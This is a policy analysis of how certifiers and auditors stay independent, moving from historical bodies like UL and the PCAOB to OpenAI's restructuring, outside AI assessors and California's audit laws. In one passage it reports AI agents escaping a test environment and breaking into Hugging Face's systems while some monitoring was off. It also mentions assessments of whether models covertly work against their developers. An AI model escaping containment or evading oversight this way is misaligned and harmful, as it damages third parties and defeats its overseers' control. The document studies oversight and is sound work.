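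A client can also influence an audit by controlling what the public sees of it. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring software company that commissioned an audit from a consultancy and had a say in how the results reached the public. Neither a ban on advice nor a central fund would have prevented that unless the auditor also had the right to publish.

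## Which restrictions lasted and what protects them

Most of the restrictions in the preceding cases are still legally in force, although several matter less than they once did. The table lists them by age.

| Restriction | Source | Began | State in late 2026 | What loosened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM belongs to its policyholders | Mutual's constitution | 1835 | In force | Nothing |
| ABS has no owners and pays no dividends | Non-profit charter | 1862 | In force | A for-profit affiliate does its other work |
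| Boiler owners control their inspectors (TÜV) | Associations' rules | 1866 | Associations remain, but few customers belong | Growth into cars, foreign clients and other work |
| UL has no private owners | Non-profit charter | 1901 | Binds the charity, but investors own about 39% of the certifier | Transfer to a subsidiary, then flotation |
| Consumer Reports takes no advertising or free samples | Own policy | 1936 or later | In force | Nothing |
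| Consumer Reports keeps its ratings out of advertisements | Own policy | 1936 or later | Replaced by paid licences | Its own decision, from about 2016 |
| Brokers jointly fund their regulator | Statute and FINRA's rules | 1939 | In force | Nothing yet, but court challenges continue |
| DNV belongs to a foundation | Foundation charter | 1978 | In force | An investor held 36.5% from 2013 to 2017 |
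| Nuclear operators jointly fund INPO | Industry agreement | 1979 | In force | Nothing |
| Joint Commission separates advice from surveys | Own policy | 1986 | In force | It controls the affiliate that sells the advice |
| Auditors may not sell certain services to audit clients | Statute | 2002 | In force | Firms advise each other's clients |
| Listed companies fund the PCAOB | Statute | 2002 | In force, with a smaller budget | SEC control of its board and budget |
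| Lloyd's Register belongs to a charity | Share ownership | 2012 | In force for ships | Sale of its management-systems certifier in 2021 |
| Certifiers of management systems may not advise on them | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | 2015 edition | In force | Sister companies may still advise |

### How the restrictions do on each test

By the legal test, Consumer Reports' ban on commercial use is the only rule in the table that its makers dropped entirely. UL, DNV and Lloyd's Register loosened their own rules by letting investors own part of the business.

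Fewer restrictions pass the conduct test. The TÜV associations still own their companies, but their members no longer share the losses when an inspection fails, so the old incentive is mostly gone. Auditors obey section 201, which still bars them from selling restricted consulting services to the companies they audit, but it has not stopped their firms from becoming consulting businesses again. FM does better because its policyholders still cover each other's fire losses.

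The verdict test requires someone to repeat the certifier's work. State inspectors rechecked the Joint Commission's work and found that it had missed most of the serious deficiencies. Port inspectors recheck the work of ship classification societies, which do well on defects that are easy to see. Comparable evidence is missing for UL, FM and Consumer Reports, so it is unclear whether rules that have lasted since 1835 or 1901 have kept verdicts honest.

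The table also over-represents certifiers that survived. UL and Lloyd's Register have archives, while a testing house that sold out to a manufacturer in 1920 probably left few records. Suppose founders set up 100 restricted certifiers in 1900, ten still exist, and eight of those still have their restriction. The restriction lasted at 80% of the survivors, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, depending on whether the other 90 dropped it or kept it until they closed. Strict restrictions may have forced some of them to close by driving away clients.

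With that caution, the cases suggest looking at who can remove a restriction and what they would gain. Consumer Reports could drop its ban on advertising as easily as it dropped its ban on commercial use, but doing so would risk the subscriptions that bring in most of its money.

### Five routes out of a restriction

The most direct way to remove a restriction is to amend the charter. The board finds out whose consent it needs, drafts new wording, holds the votes and files the result with the state. A charity can change its future purposes more easily than it can change how it uses the assets it already owns. In 1977 a California court held that Queen of Angels Hospital, whose charter committed it to running a hospital, could not lease the hospital out and spend the rent on clinics instead.

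A charity can avoid its charter altogether by moving its business into a subsidiary. It transfers its staff, contracts and brand to a new company and takes all the shares in return. Nothing of value has left the charity yet, so people have little to object to. Later the charity sells some shares, or the company issues new ones to investors. UL took this second step after twelve years, but the TÜV groups have not taken it.

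A non-profit can also sell its whole business at an appraised value and keep the money for its purpose. Blue Cross of California, a non-profit health insurer, used both this and the subsidiary route in the 1990s. It first moved most of its business into a company and sold a minority of the shares. Its full conversion later endowed two large health foundations.

A fair price protects the charity's money but doesn't keep the certifier strict. Suppose a strict certifier makes $10 million a year and an appraiser values it at ten times that, or $100 million. A buyer who expects to make $15 million a year by being more lenient would value it at $150 million using the same multiple. If the charity accepts the appraisal, the buyer gains $50 million from the leniency. If the charity holds out for $150 million, it receives that gain instead, but the new owner needs to be lenient to justify the price.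 Managers who will receive shares in the new company also have a reason to prefer a low valuation.

Mutuals convert through demutualisation. The board proposes a plan, an insurance regulator reviews it, and members vote to exchange their membership rights for shares or cash. If a mutual with 2,000 members divided $2 billion in reserves equally, each member would receive $1 million, so a member planning to leave next year would have a strong financial reason to vote yes.

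A legislature can repeal a restriction that is in a statute. That takes a bill, a majority in each chamber and usually the signature of a president or governor. The PCAOB survived a repeal attempt in 2025 because of a Senate rule about budget bills. Legislatures can also weaken a rule without repealing it, by cutting its enforcement budget or by giving a friendlier agency the power to grant exemptions.

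### Devices that block these routes

| Device | What it mainly blocks | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust law | Private use of charitable assets, and sales below value | State attorney general, through the courts | A court; the attorney general can also settle or decline to object |
| UK asset lock | Conversion to an ordinary company, and excessive payouts | The regulator of these companies | Parliament |
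| Conversion gains to charity | Demutualisation for a windfall | The charity named in the contract | The mutual and the charity together, or the mutual alone for future members |
| Outside veto share | Any change listed in the share's terms | The trustee who holds it | The same trustee, by consenting |
| Foundation ownership | Takeovers and flotation | The foundation's board and its public supervisor | The board, unless its charter forbids a sale |
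| Statute | Whatever the statute says | Regulators and courts | The legislature |

Charitable trust law covers every American charity automatically, but members of the public can seldom sue under it, so enforcement depends on an elected attorney general. That official has many other duties and may hesitate to drive a large employer out of the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI illustrates this concern. Its opening pages mention the thousands of jobs the company generates in California, and the first of its terms is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there.

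The community interest company (CIC), a British form for businesses that serve a community, has the strictest general-purpose lock in these examples. According to the government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, a CIC can't remove its asset lock or become an ordinary company. It can only dissolve or become a charity. A certifier set up as a CIC could pay its private shareholders at most 35% of its profits in total. It couldn't buy back their shares for more than they paid in, and if it closed they would get back only that investment and any unpaid dividend. Paying directors far more than their work is worth may also breach the lock, which partly answers the objection that managers can take a non-profit's surplus as salary. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Complaints about community interest companies* lists a breach of the lock among the grounds for a formal investigation.

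The asset lock on a community interest company (CIC) allows it to sell its assets at full market value. A CIC that certified kettles could sell its laboratory and its mark to investors for £20 million, and the lock would then cover the money instead of the laboratory and mark. The lock also doesn't stop the certifier from depending on fees from the firms it judges.

Some community benefit societies, another British legal form, have a similar asset lock. The law firm Wrigleys explains in *Can an asset-locked society be converted into a community interest company (CIC)?* (2022) that such a society can't alter or remove the lock, though it may become a CIC. The Financial Conduct Authority registers these societies and can issue warning and enforcement notifications when one breaches its lock, according to its *Powers against community benefit societies with statutory asset locks* (2024).

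A clause that sends conversion gains to charity lets members keep their vote but removes their financial reward. In the 1990s, many people opened accounts at British building societies, which are mutual lenders, hoping for a payment when the societies converted. From 1997, Nationwide, the largest society that stayed mutual, required new members to sign over any such payment to charity. In the example above, the member who would have received $1 million would get nothing and would have to judge the conversion on other grounds. The clause does not affect managers, who may still want shares in a converted company.

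A veto share gives an outside trustee only the right to refuse specified changes. The trustee needs no money and does not run the business. The terms must cover every way the certifier could escape its restrictions, because a trustee who can block only charter amendments cannot stop it from transferring its business to a subsidiary. A restriction can also end because the trustee agrees to the change. When the news agency Reuters floated in 1984, outside trustees received a founders share that could outvote all the others to stop anyone taking control. In 2007 they consented to a takeover by Thomson, whose controlling family would own most of the combined company.

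Foundation ownership goes further by placing the shares with a body that has no owners. The protection depends on the foundation's charter, which may let it bring in an outside investor, as DNV's foundation did. This form is harder to use in the United States, where the law penalises private foundations that hold more than about 20% of a business.

### How long Danish foundation-owned firms survive

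Denmark has the best statistical evidence on foundation ownership. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 Danish foundations, of which about 400 matter economically because they own companies. The drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk belong to foundations.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, estimated that 30% of foundation-owned Danish firms last more than 40 years, compared with 10% of other Danish limited companies. They used data from 2003 to 2012 on 394 foundation-owned firms and about 50,000 others, leaving out financial firms and very small ones. To estimate survival, they calculated the share of firms of each age that closed or merged into another company, then multiplied together the chances of surviving each year.

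The gap exaggerates the effect of ownership. Founders typically give a company to a foundation when it is about 30 years old, so companies that failed young could never become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared only firms that had reached 30. By age 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned firms had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others. This comparison is fairer, but founders may choose a foundation because their company is already stable. The foundation-owned firms were also much larger, averaging 817 employees compared with 38.

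Family firms are a closer comparison because they also have committed owners. After adjusting for size, profits and industry, the researchers found no significant difference in closures between foundation-owned and family-owned firms. Having patient owners, whether foundations or families, may explain much of the result. A *Corrigendum* (2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations had helped to fund the research. The disclosure is a reason for some caution, but it does not identify any error in the research.

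The findings apply only loosely to certifiers. The study excluded charitable foundations whose businesses were secondary to their purpose, and a foundation set up for public safety might fall into that group. A company can also last a long time without being strict. Managers left foundation-owned firms less often overall, but losses increased departures more there than at other firms, though this difference was not significant among large firms. A manager at a foundation-owned certifier could still fear for her job if the certifier lost a big client.

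### OpenAI's profit cap and non-profit control

OpenAI's history is a good test of the legal devices because its investors and staff stood to gain far more from removing a restriction than anyone at UL or DNV did. It provides little evidence about the accuracy of certificates, since OpenAI develops frontier AI and does not certify it.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary.

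In November 2023 the board used this control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were out. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without the people who wanted him back. Caputo argues that directors in this position also need safety teams that the chief executive can't appoint or dismiss at will.

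In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and the non-profit would become a separate charity. A coalition of charities and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". By then it had dropped the plan to end non-profit control, after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025.

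Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group that opposed the original plan, compares the three structures.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit control | Over management | None | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | For safety and security decisions only |
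| Non-profit's stake | About 2% | Reportedly $30bn, or 9% to 19% | 26%, or about $130bn |
| Profits above the cap | All to the non-profit | No cap | No cap, but a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold within 15 years |
| Non-profit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

Whether the non-profit gained financially depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let V be the company's total value and C the most everyone else could have received under the caps. Once V was well above C, the old terms gave the non-profit V − C. The new terms give it 0.26V, leaving aside the right to extra shares and any later dilution. The old terms are therefore better when V − C > 0.26V, or when V is more than about 1.35 times C.

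OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the caps to work out C, so this example assumes a figure of $1 trillion. At a value of $500 billion, the non-profit has $130 billion under the new terms, compared with about $10 billion under the old ones. At $3 trillion, it would have $780 billion instead of $2 trillion. The restructuring therefore gave the non-profit more if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but much less in the extraordinary success that the cap was meant for.

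### What the attorneys general required

Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California agreement set out the conditions on which the two attorneys general would not object:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
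- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second non-profit director had to be in the same position.
- The non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its special shares, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the plan.

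The special Class N shares work like a veto share. While the non-profit holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and the company needs its approval to change the mission or sell the business. But most of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the holder is not an outsider. Under the California agreement, the non-profit's board decides whether to give up the shares. The attorney general can use the 21 days to prepare a lawsuit but has no veto.

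Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If every ordinary share carries one vote on this, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to agree to reach two-thirds without the support of the non-profit's 26%. If new share issues cut the non-profit's stake to 15%, about 78% would be enough.

### Opposing views and the first year

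Supporters of the deal stress that the non-profit kept control. Senator Chris Coons's office praised the deal for this and for leaving the company flexible enough to compete, in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025). Elon Musk's lawyer, who was suing to undo the change, said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the first proposal, and worried that the right to extra shares rewards the non-profit for speed.

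The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overlooks the attempt to dismiss Altman, though the way the attempt ended supports Weissman's broader point. Testimony in Musk's lawsuit now provides some evidence against him. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The dates and reasons are not public, so outsiders can't judge how much the delays hurt the business.

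In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI met the requirement for a second separate director by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, compiled by critics, notes that nine of the non-profit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

A harder test came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not have to be stopped, and some of the company's monitoring was not running on the tests. The safety committee, made up of part-time directors, can halt a release, but only if it learns of the danger in time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff or that anyone had told it about the earlier warning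 signs.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the defendants include the non-profit as well as the company. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same problem and that it had investigated the attack openly and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. The reported claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, which California could also bring against a developer that had never had a non-profit parent.

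## The organisations assessing frontier AI in 2026

A small group of organisations examines frontier AI from outside the companies that build it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research look for dangerous abilities and behaviour in new models. Transluce does similar work and builds tools for analysing what AI agents have done. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. The AI Underwriting Company certifies AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them.

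The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is in a different category because it studies and promotes auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that isn't exactly trying to be an auditor, although it plans some pilot audits.

The assessments of frontier models described here end in a report, not a certificate that the model is safe. The assessors also depend on developers for access, because unreleased models and training records are not for sale. Consumer Reports can buy a kettle in a shop and test it, but an AI assessor needs the developer's permission to do its work even if it turns down the developer's money.

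### Legal form and income

In this table, a dash means that the answer is unconfirmed.

| Organisation | Legal form | Money from developers | Free access or computing | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Declines payment for evaluations | Has accepted both | – |
| Apollo Research | – | – | Model access | A product called Watcher |
| Transluce | Non-profit | None for its OpenAI pilot | Computing, devices and workspace | Docent, a tool for analysing AI agents |
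| AVERI | Non-profit | Donations from some developers' employees | Five developers have offered credits | Research and advocacy |
| Irregular | Investor-backed company | Developers are among its customers | Model access | Security research |
| AI Underwriting Company | Investor-backed company | – | – | Standard, certification and insurance |

METR separated from another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023 and is funded mainly by donations. It has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

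Transluce is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the project. OpenAI will cover the computing and lend devices and workspace. The commitment applies only to this pilot, so it doesn't settle whether Transluce would accept a fee from another developer.

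AVERI is also a 501(c)(3). Its donors include several non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, former employees, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in demand for audits. According to Brundage, no donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits for using their models.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or by covering the cost of using its models, according to its 2025 post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. Some decline, and OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. The post links to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular without identifying which of them took money.

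Free computing creates a milder version of the client-pays problem. Suppose a non-profit tests ten models a year and each test uses $200,000 of computing. If developers donate all of it, the non-profit saves $2 million, which may be more than it could raise from donors. A developer that dislikes one report can decline to donate computing for the next test. A promise not to tie payment to results covers the current test, but the assessor may still worry about losing free computing for the next one.

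Apollo started in 2023 as a project sponsored by the non-profit Rethink Priorities. Neither that sponsorship nor its reputation as a research group determines its current legal form. Apollo promotes a product called Watcher on its website alongside its research. If AI developers buy it, Apollo has the same kind of conflict of interest as UL Solutions, which sells other services to the manufacturers it certifies.

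In 2025, Irregular raised $80 million from venture capital firms and the AI Underwriting Company raised $15 million. Their investors expect a return, so neither company operates under a non-distribution constraint. An insurer has some reason to want accurate assessments, as Factory Mutual's history shows, but only to the extent that it bears the losses itself. If the AI Underwriting Company arranged a $10 million policy and other insurers carried 95% of the risk, a bad certificate could cost it at most $500,000 in claims.

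### Shares in the companies under assessment

Many people with the skills to assess frontier AI have worked for a frontier AI company, and these companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. Suppose a researcher leaves a developer, keeps $2 million of its shares and joins an assessor. If her report delays a model and the developer loses 3% of its value, she loses $60,000. A rule that makes her wait a year before assessing her old employer would not remove this conflict of interest. She would have to sell the shares to remove it, which can be difficult when a company isn't listed.

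It is unconfirmed whether any of the six organisations allows its staff to own shares in AI developers. In their embedded pilot, OpenAI can screen Transluce's people for conflicts of interest as well as for security. A developer has a legitimate reason to check whether the people assessing it own shares in a rival, but much less reason to object if they own shares in the developer itself. This check therefore can't replace a rule that the assessing organisation enforces on its own staff.

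### AEF-1 and the proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

The assessors have begun to write common rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, of which AVERI is a founding member, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The standard deals with conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, and has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

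Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A reader who learns that the developer supplied the assessor's computing power still can't tell whether the assessor softened the report's wording to keep it. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard" that needs a more detailed successor.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further. They want auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information, and they accept both for-profit and non-profit auditors. To protect independence, they recommend four measures:

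- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement should stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period.
- Researchers and policymakers should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

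The second measure, like the shipping societies' transfer-of-class agreement, reduces what a client can gain by switching. A developer has less reason to change auditors if they all demand the same access and publication rights. The measure can't make auditors equally strict in judging what they find. The fourth addresses the pressure to be lenient more directly, but the paper's main recommendations do not choose a payment system. The Gujarat experiment combined central payment with random assignment and repeat checks, and AI auditing would probably need some version of all three.

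For enforcement, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke auditors' accreditation. They define four levels of assurance. The first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, relies heavily on information from the company. The second requires more access and less trust in the company's statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception. Even an independent auditor can't provide a higher level of assurance if the developer controls most of what it sees.

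Contributors to the paper work for AVERI, METR, Apollo, Transluce, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, among others. Several of them could gain work or influence if auditing expands. The paper says that authorship does not imply an employer's endorsement. It also calls for an outside body to discipline auditors, which would constrain some of the same organisations.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

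In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-level access inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research supported the idea in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that tests of a finished model come too late. A model can cause harm while only the company's staff are using it, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

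OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
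| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes | A single training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR can choose what to investigate within the selected run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's own proposal for an alignment assessment. The scope of a second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring systems, had not yet been agreed.

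Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It is a venture-backed company whose investors in 2025 included Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Even so, a company that a developer might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer beyond the fee an ordinary auditor receives.

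Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can examine relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. An outsider may struggle to tell whether information was withheld for security or because it was unfavourable, since evidence of a serious safety failure will often be security-sensitive too.

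Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. It can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer tells an assessor that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could check the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

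Transluce's staff will see the raw reasoning that models write before answering and will test at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI must approve each team member and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest of its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

These terms are better for assessors than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required OpenAI's written approval before an assessor published anything and made the contract's terms confidential. Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit, so the committee will receive some evidence directly from people OpenAI does not employ.

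### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics mostly welcomed the assessors but said their access fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

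Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism.

Three employees who had worked on safety also criticised the programme after OpenAI fired them. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals may make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell assessors.

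OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. The lack of standards fairly explains cautious early rules, but Altman had already named one when he promised employee-like access.

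A company has good reasons to keep outsiders out of its Slack, which contains personal and commercial information as well as safety discussions. But some of the most important evidence about the Hugging Face attack concerned what staff knew and decided. An assessor who sees only selected training records and talks only to approved employees could easily miss evidence such as the staff's advice in June that the suspicious activity didn't have to be stopped.

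Time also limits assessments. The team that investigated the attack included two people from METR and spent a total of six days on site. It had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and it acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'. Four months inside the company should let Apollo check much more of its evidence by hand.

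By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public about what the agreement allowed. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had confined his team to one part of a single model's training, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). An OpenAI staff member replied that this part was the full training run of a frontier model. Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. The public heard about the dispute before any report appeared because Apollo had the right to describe the limits placed on it.

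### Anthropic's pledge compared with OpenAI's contracts

Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access came first and sets a higher standard than OpenAI's agreements do. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later published a second essay on pacing AI development, which describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own towards the legislation he wants.

A pledge is still much less specific than a contract. Employee-level access could mean reading Slack and talking freely to engineers, or it could mean a company laptop with limited permissions. It also doesn't specify who pays the assessors. An assessor with a desk, salary and manager at the developer would see a great deal but have little independence. A proper comparison would look at who chooses the assessors, what they may publish about unreleased models and whether Anthropic can end the arrangement after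 a bad report.

### Written restrictions and policies a board could change

As non-profits, Transluce, AVERI and METR are under the non-distribution constraint. It doesn't stop them from charging AI developers for assessments or selling them software, and any of them could move its business into a company, as UL did. The rules that matter most to an assessor's independence therefore usually come from sources other than this constraint.

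| Rule | Source | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce and AVERI may not distribute surplus | Charity law | The charity could transfer its business and keep the proceeds |
| METR declines payment for evaluations | Its own policy | A decision by METR |
| Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI | Terms of one pilot | The pilot ends after six weeks |
| No donor provides most of AVERI's money | The present mix of donors | One large gift |
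| OpenAI may not withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable | Agreement with OpenAI | The agreement ends, or both sides amend it |
| OpenAI does not tie payment to results | OpenAI's stated practice | A decision by OpenAI |

A charter could make some of these commitments harder to drop. For example, Transluce's charter could ban it from accepting developers' money and give an outside trustee a veto over any change. But an assessor's charter cannot give it a right of access. That right lasts only as long as the agreement with the developer, unless a law requires the developer to grant it.

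## What new laws and proposals require of AI certifiers

California now regulates AI auditors, although it does not yet require AI developers to hire them or give them access. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that his office describes as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and sets rules on their independence. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher status, state designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO).

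Several other measures would require audits or set up a different body to oversee them. A dash in this table means the answer is unconfirmed.

| Measure | Audits compulsory? | Who may audit | Who chooses the auditor | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | Registered auditors, some with IVO status | The developer | Signed, but not yet in operation |
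| California's November recommendations | Yes | IVOs with a state licence | Possibly the state | Awaiting legislation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Independent third parties | – | Passed by July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Yes | Third parties | – | A discussion draft in mid-2026 |
| White House Accord | No | External auditors | – | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | – | Auditors it certifies | – | A plan, according to unnamed sources |

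The California laws require no particular legal form. SB 813 defines an AI auditor broadly enough to include individuals, partnerships, universities, non-profits and companies, so a charity like Transluce and an investor-backed company like Irregular could both apply to become IVOs.

### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. One such law is SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Checking whether OpenAI follows its framework would probably count as a covered audit. Measuring what a new model can do might not, so METR and Apollo Research could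 perhaps do some of their work without registering.

Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not do an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such an interest by itself.
- They may not evaluate their own work, including anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
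- They may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The people doing an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company until their part in it is over.

The rule on financial interests would probably apply to a researcher who still owned $2 million of shares in the developer she was auditing, however long ago she stopped working there. The rules are less clear on auditors that also sell advice to the developers they audit. AB 1405 has no list of banned services like the one in section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An auditor could not design a developer's monitoring system and then audit it, but it could perhaps train the developer's staff or advise on an unrelated product, unless the agency decided that the income would impair the auditor's judgement.

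The rule on jobs has an obvious gap, because the enacted law lets auditors start negotiating a salary with a developer as soon as they finish auditing it. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the legislature dropped this. The leak of PCAOB inspection plans to KPMG shows that the hope of a job with a firm under inspection can lead to misconduct.

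Licensed accountants and their firms meet AB 1405's independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares them a second set of rules, but a large accounting firm and a small AI laboratory could answer to different authorities for the same kind of audit.

The registration form covers an auditor's methods, its certifications and the laws it audits against. It doesn't have to cover who owns or funds the auditor, so the compulsory entries would not show whether an auditor was a charity or belonged to an AI developer's largest investor.

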